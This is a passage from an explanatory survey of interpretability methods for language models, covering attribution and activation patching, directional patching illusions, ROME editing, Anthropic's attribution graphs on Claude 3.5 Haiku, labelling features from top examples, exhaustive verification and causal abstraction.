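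They recommend the logit difference for this reason, but even with that measure, scanning heads one at a time detected only one of the three name movers. This was not enough to recover the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by tracing individual paths.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which is manageable, but it also has 36,864 neurons in its MLPs, and current models have far more. Researchers therefore often use an approximation called **attribution patching**.

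Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch would make to that activation. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates it as

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g · δ,

where g is the gradient, the rate at which M changes for very small changes in a. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that engineers use in training, gives the gradient for every component at once. The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between a and a + δ, and it can be badly wrong if M curves.

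Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the size of this error and add a term for the curvature:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, records how the gradient itself changes. Computing this term takes only one more backward pass per component.

An invented function, M(a) = a + 3a² − 2a³, shows when the extra term helps. The patch starts at a = 0, where the gradient is 1 and the second derivative is 6. For a small patch, δ = 0.1, the true effect is 0.128. Attribution patching gives 0.1, and the corrected estimate is 0.13. For a large patch, δ = 1, the true effect is 2. Attribution patching gives 1, but the correction overshoots to 4 because the curvature falls as a increases. Splitting the patch into two equal steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature halfway gives 2.5, and five steps give 2.08. With K steps, the error is proportional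 to 1/K².

Both patterns occurred in real models. Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects in each test and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
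| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction more than doubled the error, as in the example with δ = 1. On the factual prompts, even the five-step correction left errors of 40% or more, so researchers still need to patch the important components directly on such tasks.

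Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. Earlier corrections focused on the curvature at the component itself, but in three model families that curvature was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network (correlation 0.04). When Zhang and Wang tried to correct the estimates with the component's curvature alone, the error exceeded 750%.

Such errors can change which heads researchers include in a circuit. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one head in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest. The correction raised the head to 12th.

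Zhang and Wang decide which estimates to correct by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. In a sample of 3,600 components from Pythia-410M, this ratio was above 0.3 for 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the estimates with a ratio above 0.3 were that far off, so the ratio is better for choosing what to recheck than for deciding what to discard.

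All these errors are measured against activation patching, so a perfect approximation would reproduce any misleading results it gives.

### Patching a direction

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also patch single directions within a component's activations. They change how far the activation extends along the chosen direction and leave everything at right angles to it alone. If v is a vector of length 1 that points in that direction, the patched activation is

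h patched = h corrupted + (v · h clean − v · h corrupted) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network how this can go wrong. The network turns a number x into three activations, (x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2x₂ + x₃, which is simply x. Let the clean input be 1, with activations (1, 0, 1) and output 1. Let the corrupted input be −1, with activations (−1, 0, −1) and output −1. Patching from clean to corrupted along four directions gives:

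| Direction | Patched activations | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | 0% |
| x₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | 0% |
| x₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | 100% |

The network's output normally depends only on x₃. Makelov and colleagues call the activation x₁ *disconnected* because it differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. They call x₂ *dormant* because it could change the output but is 0 on every input. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two, so patching along it takes the difference between the inputs from x₁ and writes it into x₂, where it affects the output. Recovery is complete even though x₃ still has its corrupted value of −1.

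Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John went" and "John and Mary went", each followed by "John gave". They used gradient descent to search for a direction that would transfer the position signal from one sentence to the other and make the network wrongly answer "John".

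The correct completion of both sentences is "Mary", so the usual recovery formula would divide by a number close to zero. The patch's effect was instead measured as the fraction of the original logit difference that it removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the network prefers the wrong name.

They searched the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0), which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but seemed to contribute little to the task. Patching the direction they found removed 46.7% of the logit difference on test sentences with new names and templates. But patching the whole MLP increased the logit difference by 8%, so the network became slightly more confident in the right answer.

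The structure of an MLP makes such a result possible. This one computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they took a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8 and removed the part that the name movers don't read, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They conclude that the network uses the residual-stream direction, and that the MLP direction mostly works like the combination of x₁ and x₂ in the tiny network.

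### Illusion or discovery

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label and the test behind it.

They apply the test to x₃, the activation the tiny network really uses. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives only 20% of the original effect, so the test would classify x₃ as an illusion too.

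However, this calculation depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the whole effect. Wu and colleagues expected such rescaling to make the problem worse, but here it removes their counterexample. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test after rescaling, though, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than x₃ does. The test therefore can't identify the true route in a network that outputs a single number. It is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs, where different directions can affect the output in different ways.

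Wu and colleagues also argue that the tiny network has no single correct description. If researchers measure its activations along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and x₃, the three contributions to the output are x, −x and x. The first direction, the supposedly misleading one, is then a real route from input to output, but the second normally cancels its contribution. Patching the first direction from an input x′ gives x′ − x + x = x′. Both descriptions fit the network exactly, so Wu and colleagues see the result as a discovery about how the network represents its input.

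Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network and admit they have no general definition of a true explanation. For GPT-2, they argue that strong signals that almost exactly cancel are unlikely to be common. That argument is doubtful because the negative name movers work against the name movers, and in several model families each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. Their other argument is more convincing, because they could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. If a patch can succeed in an MLP that has learned nothing, finding a successful one is little evidence of what the trained MLP does.

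The two groups also disagree about whether the effect in the MLP was large enough to need explaining. The patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve a logit difference by changing a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But on this task, removing 46.7% of GPT-2's average logit difference changes "Mary" from more than 30 times as probable as "John" to six or seven times as probable.

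Some of Wu and colleagues' results show why counting changed answers can be misleading. When they searched for the position signal in the combined output of the attention heads in layer 8, patching changed about 48% of the answers. When they searched each head separately, patching changed 0% of the answers for every head. The heads evidently carry the signal together, but no single head shifts the logits enough to change an answer.

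There is less disagreement about the MLP itself than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that patching in the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers, while patching in the MLP changed only 4%. They too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any of the position signal.

Makelov and colleagues advise researchers to search for directions in the residual stream, which all information at a given position must pass through, and to check how other components write to and read from any direction they find. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend patching the disconnected and dormant parts separately. In the tiny network, neither part has any effect when patched alone, which reveals the problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, also recommend that researchers state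 their assumption that a patch activates no dormant route.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often test a claim about where a network stores a fact by changing the network at that place. For example, the editing method ROME can change the weights of a single MLP so that the network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, had used activation patching with noise to argue that GPT-style models look up facts in their middle-layer MLPs, and they edited the weights there.

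Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that a successful edit at the chosen place is incomplete evidence, because it doesn't show that edits work better where patching effects are stronger, that the edit has to be at the chosen place, or that no other place would be better. They found that the place where patching located a fact was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. ROME also worked in layers where, according to the patching results, the network did not store the fact.

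They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 2% to 51% scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

Patching may have located the facts badly, which would explain the mismatch. Zhang and Nanda's results make this plausible, since the peak in the middle layers nearly disappeared when they replaced the subject instead of adding noise. Another possible explanation is that a fact is spread over several layers, so no single layer is the right one to find or edit.

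A third possibility is that both methods work but test different things. Patching measures which components carry the difference between two prompts, while an edit can add something the network never had. Every MLP writes to the residual stream, so a layer that isn't involved in recalling where the Eiffel Tower stands can still be edited to write "Rome" to the stream for later layers to use.

Makelov and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate a ROME edit by changing the MLP's activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The imitation therefore depended on the same combination of disconnected and dormant parts as in the tiny network, and ROME edits may work the same way. Makelov and colleagues also cite studies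 in which editing one fact often failed to change related facts that should also have changed, as would be expected if an edit overrides the network's answer without changing what it has stored.

A successful edit shows that researchers can control an answer by changing a certain layer, but it is weak evidence that the network stores the fact there. ROME can still be useful as a tool, since someone who wants to correct a model's answer may not care how the edit works.

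### Activations outside the normal range

In the tiny network, x₂ is 0 on every input, but the misleading patch sets it to 1, so the result depends on how the network behaves in a state that no input can produce. Makelov and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-2. Before the patch, the MLP's output barely distinguished between the two name orders along the direction that the name movers respond to. Afterwards, it distinguished them strongly and in the opposite sense.

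A patch that pushes activations outside their normal range can still lead to a correct conclusion, as long as later parts of the network don't respond to the abnormal part. Patching x₃, the route the network really uses, gives (−1, 0, 1). No input produces that combination either, because x₁ and x₃ are always equal, but the conclusion is still correct because the output ignores x₁.

The values researchers copy are within the range of activations that inputs can produce, but the result of the patch can fall outside it, as both examples show. Wu and colleagues write that these patches stay within that range, which is always true only of the copied values. Patching a whole component can cause the same problem. A head's restored activation is normal for the clean sentence, but the later layers receive it together with activations from the corrupted sentence, a mixture they may never have processed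 before.

In an MLP, researchers can calculate which changes won't affect the next step. This is harder in the residual stream because many later components read from it. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small where a change would leave all these components unaffected, so any abnormal change there could affect the output. Searching the residual stream, as they advise, avoids the dormant routes inside an MLP, but it can't guarantee that the patched activations are normal.

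Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest several checks for edits to features found by sparse autoencoders that also apply to patching. Researchers can use replacement values that occur naturally, vary the strength of the change, and compare it with random changes of the same size. They can also measure effects on unrelated tasks, which may reveal general damage. How much these checks matter depends on the claim. An abnormal activation that reliably makes a model answer in French is a good way to control the model. But if the claim is that the activation normally determines the model's language, researchers also need to show that the activation takes such values when the model answers in French without intervention.

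## Evidence from single cases

Results from ablation and patching are usually averages over many prompts, and an average can hide large differences between them. Some researchers instead look at cases one at a time. They may trace how a network handles one input, which shows at most what happened on that input, or describe a component from the few inputs that activate it most strongly. If the problem is small enough, they can also divide all possible inputs into cases and check every one, so that their conclusions cover all inputs.

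### A replacement network that is easier to read

Anthropic developed *attribution graphs* to trace how a model processes a single input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this substitute, a *cross-layer transcoder*, takes what the MLPs receive and estimates what they would output. Its units are features, of which very few are active at any time. Each feature gets its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, and D(k→l) is the matrix that turns them into a contribution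 to layer l, the estimated MLP output at layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l).

Training a transcoder reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the real output, while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by including only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

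To study a prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant, and they hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is no evidence that the two models work the same way. Suppose part of the original computes x² and its substitute computes 2x. At x = 3 the results are 9 and 6, and adding a constant 3 makes them agree. At x = 4 the original gives 16 and the corrected substitute gives 11. The researchers can detect this difference only by changing the input or the activations.

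### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph to find out which.

The nodes of such a graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error constants and the possible outputs. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

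A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target, along paths that do not pass through other features. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. With invented numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 4 from features for Texas, 3 from features that promote capitals in general and −1 from everything else, which makes 6. If researchers reversed the sign of the Texas features, the total would be −4 + 3 − 1 = −2, and the feature would switch off.

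A full graph can have millions of arrows. Automatic pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and name each group based on the texts that activate its features and the words those features promote.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. Both routes led to "say Austin" features and then to the answer. The graph also had direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku reasons in two steps here and also uses a shortcut.

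They tested this in the original model, using feature labels and groups they had fixed beforehand. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features became less active, while the "Texas" features stayed much the same. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

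In a further test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and took the "California" features from that run. When they activated these features on the original Dallas prompt and inhibited the "Texas" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, although places that are not U.S. states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

### How much the interventions add

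Some of these results were bound to agree with the graph. During an intervention, the researchers fix the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer and keep the attention patterns at their original values. Within those layers, one feature's direct effect on another follows from the same weights they used to draw the arrow between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that an experimenter who inhibits feature A gets the direct effect on feature B "for free". The informative results come further along the chain, such as whether the effect on B then changes C and the output. In the Dallas case, the changed answers are better evidence than the drop in the "Texas" features.

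The researchers also had some freedom in how they intervened. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change an answer, they often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation or insert new ones at well above their usual strength. In one test, they turned requests for antonyms into requests for synonyms by inserting the synonym features at six times their normal activation. The answers changed only when the features were inserted at more than about four times normal. As with patches that push activations outside their normal range, these results are better evidence that the features can control the answer than that they normally do.

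Ameisen and colleagues also ran more systematic checks on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence the graph implied. They then made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. The two responses were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers, so a graph is a better guide to short chains than to long ones.

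The number of steps in a graph may differ from the number in the model. Because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, it can replace a series of similar steps. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. It also left out a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism. For the Dallas prompt, the swap supports the claim that a representation of the state comes between the city and the answer, but it doesn't establish that there are exactly two steps.

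### Selected successes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call "existence proofs", and they warn that the sample is biased by what their tools can detect. This selection matters little for a claim about the Dallas prompt itself, but it is a serious problem for the conclusion that Haiku usually answers such questions in two steps, because Haiku may handle the prompts that gave unclear graphs differently.

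The researchers did test some claims on more than one prompt. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. They also inserted features for a chosen word into 25 randomly sampled poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. The 70% figure measures how reliably the inserted features control the ending. The share of poems with planning features is closer to a measure of how often Haiku plans, though the transcoder may have missed some planned words.

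Some failures occur because the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. On a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph linked the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but did not show how the model selected it. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small would presumably cause the same difficulty, because its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. Other failures occur because the error constants dominate. When Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal's source.

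Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version of the method that outside groups could use on models with public weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe it in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, report in a joint follow-up that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on a public website. The Dallas result recurred in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, again alongside a shortcut.

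The follow-up also reported that an attribution graph may not show a model's general method, a limitation that no single graph could have revealed. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition contain "lookup table" features, each for a particular combination of inputs. The transcoder may have broken a continuous structure into separate pieces. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe the graphs as "execution traces" of one run. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but researchers need many related prompts to find out how it computes x + y.

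*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) extends the method to selected words in a model's written reasoning. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that process images and text, with human experts still working out the final circuit. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted it to image generators and used the graph to choose features that would override a model's default colour for an object. These features corrected the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than features chosen only because they were active together. On one of the three generators, however, the features from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

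### Describing a component by its strongest examples

All these graphs depend on labels such as "Texas". Researchers commonly label a neuron or feature by running a large collection of text through the network and reading the passages that activate that neuron or feature most.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how this can mislead. They read the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The top sentences for neuron 221 had an obvious theme in one dataset, a different theme in a second, and a third theme in BookCorpus, a collection of books. Anyone who had used only one dataset would have been confident in a wrong interpretation of the neuron. According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the concepts that such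 neurons seemed to encode in different datasets were entirely unrelated.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest distinguishing directions that track a concept within one dataset from directions that track it everywhere. A dataset covers only some of what people write about. If a neuron responds to several kinds of sentence, its strongest examples will come from whichever kind is common or extreme in that dataset.

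Selecting examples by activation strength can also mislead within a single dataset. Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 words. The 100 strongest activations average 10 and all occur in texts about baseball. The other 9,900 average 1, and only 5% of them occur in such texts. Someone who reads the top 20 examples will call it a baseball neuron, but only 595 of the 10,000 activations, or 6%, fit that label. Weighting each activation by its strength raises baseball's share to just 14%. Real networks seem to show this pattern. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations, and that small feature activations often mix several meanings.

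Researchers can correct for this by sampling across the whole range of activations. Ameisen and colleagues show each feature's strongest examples alongside weaker ones, down to zero activation. The examples still depend on the dataset, so the texts should also come from varied sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a broad collection of texts and found that the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two parts of the collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

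A good label should also predict activations on texts that were not used to write it. Researchers can test this themselves or have a language model simulate the neuron from its label. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for a label as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderate if the label predicts which unseen texts will and won't activate the feature. Stronger evidence comes from near misses, texts that resemble the positive examples but should leave the feature inactive.

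One feature in Haiku responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow. A near miss such as 7 + 8 would have helped separate the two descriptions, since the sum ends in 5 but doesn't involve 6 and 9. They discovered the mistake when they plotted the feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For addition problems in that format, the plot shows every case in which the feature is active, so it has no sampling bias.

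The explanation is complete only for that format. Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6 + 9 feature active in astronomical tables and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so its publication year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Checking every possible case

Mathematicians often prove a claim by dividing it into cases that together cover every possibility. For example, these four conditions on two statements A and B can't all hold: at least one statement is true; at least one is false; A is true or B is false; A is false or B is true. If both statements are true, the second condition fails. If only A is true, the fourth fails, and if only B is true, the third fails. If neither is true, the first fails. There are no other cases.

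Problems of this kind, in which each condition mentions two statements or their negations, are called 2-SAT. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether ten such conditions on up to five statements can all be true at once. It was right on 99.76% of test problems. They propose that its first layer works out what each condition requires and its second layer goes through the possible combinations of true and false. Five statements have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so a small network can cover them all.

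The network's proposed algorithm is exhaustive in this sense, but the researchers' check of it was not. They tested it on a random sample of problems. To compare the network with the algorithm, they translated activations into symbols, such as the conditions the network had identified, and symbols back into activations. They then estimated how often each of four requirements failed:

- Up to each point, the algorithm run from the start gives the same symbols as the network's activations.
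- Each single step of the algorithm, given the network's own preceding state, gives the same result as the network.
- The network's answer stays the same when the algorithm replaces all of its steps up to a given point.
- The answer stays the same when the algorithm replaces one step.

Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on up to 50% of inputs, and with twenty steps it could be wrong on all of them.

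A sample can put an upper bound on the failure rate but can't rule out failures. If 80,000 random problems produced no failures, researchers could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.004% for problems drawn in the same way. Checking every problem would remove the remaining doubt but would take too long even here. There are 80 ways to write a condition about two different statements out of five, counting order, so there are 80¹⁰, or about 10¹⁹, sequences of ten conditions. At a million problems per second, the check would take about 340,000 years. An exhaustive check is even less feasible for ordinary language, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10²³ texts of only five tokens.

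A proof can cover many inputs without running the network on any of them. Suppose researchers can show from the weights that, for a group of inputs, the right answer's logit leads by 3 before ten leftover terms are added. If each term can change that lead by at most 0.2, together they can reduce it by at most 2, so the network must be right on the entire group. If the limit is 0.4 each, they could reduce it by 4, more than the whole lead, so the proof fails even if the terms nearly cancel on every real input.

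*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs of this general kind, which guarantee a minimum accuracy for small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that small errors with no known structure accumulated, as in the example with a limit of 0.4.

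Researchers can be certain of a network's accuracy without being certain of its mechanism, since different algorithms can give the same outputs. To establish the mechanism exhaustively, they would have to check requirements like those of Palumbo and colleagues on every input, and the result still wouldn't cover inputs outside the problem.

### How one case can test a claim

A single case can count for or against a claim without any such guarantee. In *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, Cartwright (2021) discusses evidence for *singular* causal claims, which concern what a cause did or will do in one particular setting. She writes the outcome y for an individual u as

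y(u) = β(u) x(u) + w(u),

where x(u) is 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, β(u) is its effect on that individual, and w(u) stands for all other causes. A well-run randomised trial estimates the average of β(u) over the people in the study. This average may be zero because the cause does nothing, or because it helps half of them and harms the other half.

Nobody can directly observe a treatment's effect on one patient, because the same person can't both receive and not receive it at the same time. Even a single-patient trial has to compare different periods. In a neural network, researchers can run the same prompt with and without an ablation, so they can measure the ablation's effect exactly for that prompt and replacement value. How the ablation produced the effect remains uncertain.

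For that question, Cartwright recommends writing down each step from cause to outcome, the principle by which it leads to the next, the other factors it needs and anything that could derail it. Researchers then look for evidence on each of these smaller claims, usually with different methods. For the Dallas prompt, the steps are from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The second step also needs the request for a capital, and inhibiting the "capital" features gives evidence of that. Information about Dallas must also reach the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Attention moves it there, but the graph doesn't show why the model attends where it does. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is separate from this process and could produce the right answer if the process failed.

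Social scientists who explain single events, such as the outbreak of a war, call this kind of work process tracing. They distinguish between two useful tests. A true claim will almost certainly pass a *hoop test*, so failing it is strong evidence against the claim, while passing it is only weak evidence in favor. A claim will hardly ever pass a *smoking-gun test* unless it is true, so passing it is strong evidence for the claim, while failing it is only weak evidence against.

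The likelihood ratio measures the strength of either test. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the claim is that a step through Texas contributes to the answer "Austin", and the only alternative is a memorised shortcut. The probabilities here are invented:

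| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Ratio after a pass | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" features are active before the answer | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Swapping in "California" gives "Sacramento" | 60% | 3% | 20 | 0.41 |

The first test is a hoop test. A model could easily activate "Texas" features on reading "Dallas" without using them, so passing raises even odds only to 1.6 to 1, while failing would lower them to 1 to 20. The second test, the swap, is a smoking-gun test. If the model passes both, the odds rise to about 33 to 1, a probability of 97%. If it passes the first but fails the second, the probability is about 40%. The second row has to be estimated given the first result, or the same evidence could be counted twice.

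The ratio of 20 depends on the 3%, which is the easiest figure to get wrong. "California" features might promote the word "Sacramento" in any context, with no step that looks up a capital. If that gave the test a 50% chance of passing, the ratio would be only 1.2. Researchers could test this by making the same swap in a prompt that asks for something else, such as a state's largest city. If the answer were still "Sacramento", the original result would be weak evidence that the model looks up capitals.

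Repeated attempts weaken the test in a similar way. If each swap has an independent 3% chance of succeeding by accident, researchers who try ten layers and report the best result have a 26% chance of at least one accidental success. Even if a true claim were then certain to pass, the ratio would be no more than 4. Attempts at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the loss would probably be smaller, but choosing the layer in advance would avoid it.

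## Simulating a proposed mechanism and comparing it with the network

The California swap tested one prediction about one prompt. Researchers who can state every step of a claimed mechanism can test it more thoroughly by writing it as a program and comparing its outputs with the network's on thousands of inputs. Because programs with different steps can give the same outputs, the researchers also change a quantity inside the program, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether both give the same new answer. The program is a hypothesis written beforehand, whereas engineers train a replacement network to imitate a model's parts.

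### One swap and two predictions

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and one group of its neurons may hold the sum of the first two. Researchers run the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 7), and patch the group's activations into a run on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3). When they also make the same swap in a program and compare its output with the network's, they call the procedure an **interchange intervention**.

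Without the swap, both programs output 6. Program A adds the first two numbers first, so moving its stored sum from the source into the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. Program B adds the last two first, so moving its stored sum gives 1 + 12 = 13. If the network outputs 12 after the swap, the group acts like A's stored sum and not like B's. If it outputs 13, the group does not act like A's stored sum. If it still outputs 6, nothing in the group that differs between the two inputs affects the answer.

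Researchers have to choose the source with care. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues illustrated the method with the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), for which A gives 9 + 3 and B gives 1 + 11, both 12. In general, if the base is (x, y, z) and the source is (x′, y′, z′), A predicts x′ + y′ + z and B predicts x + y′ + z′. These differ only if the first and third numbers change by different amounts. Even (4, 5, 7) leaves a gap, because a third program, which adds the first and last numbers first, also predicts 13. The source (4, 6, 8) separates all the candidates:

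| What the swapped group carries | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First number | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Second number | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Third number | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Sum of first and second | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of first and third | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Sum of second and third | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 16 | 18 |

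None of these sources can distinguish a group that holds a sum from one that holds the same numbers separately, because the swap moves all the numbers together. This happened when Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. A program that stored only the total matched the network perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, where the three numbers were still separate. They call this program the trivial model because it leaves out the steps and fits any network that gets the sums right.

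### Causal abstraction and its score

The general theory behind these comparisons treats the network and the program as two causal models, one detailed and one simple. An *alignment* links each variable in the program to a part of the network and includes a translation, τ, from activations to the variable's values. The program is a **causal abstraction** of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i on the linked parts,

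τ(N(x | i)) = A(τ(x) | τ(i)),

where N is the network and A is the program. On the left, researchers intervene in the network, run it and translate the resulting state. On the right, they translate the input and the intervention and run the program. The results have to agree.

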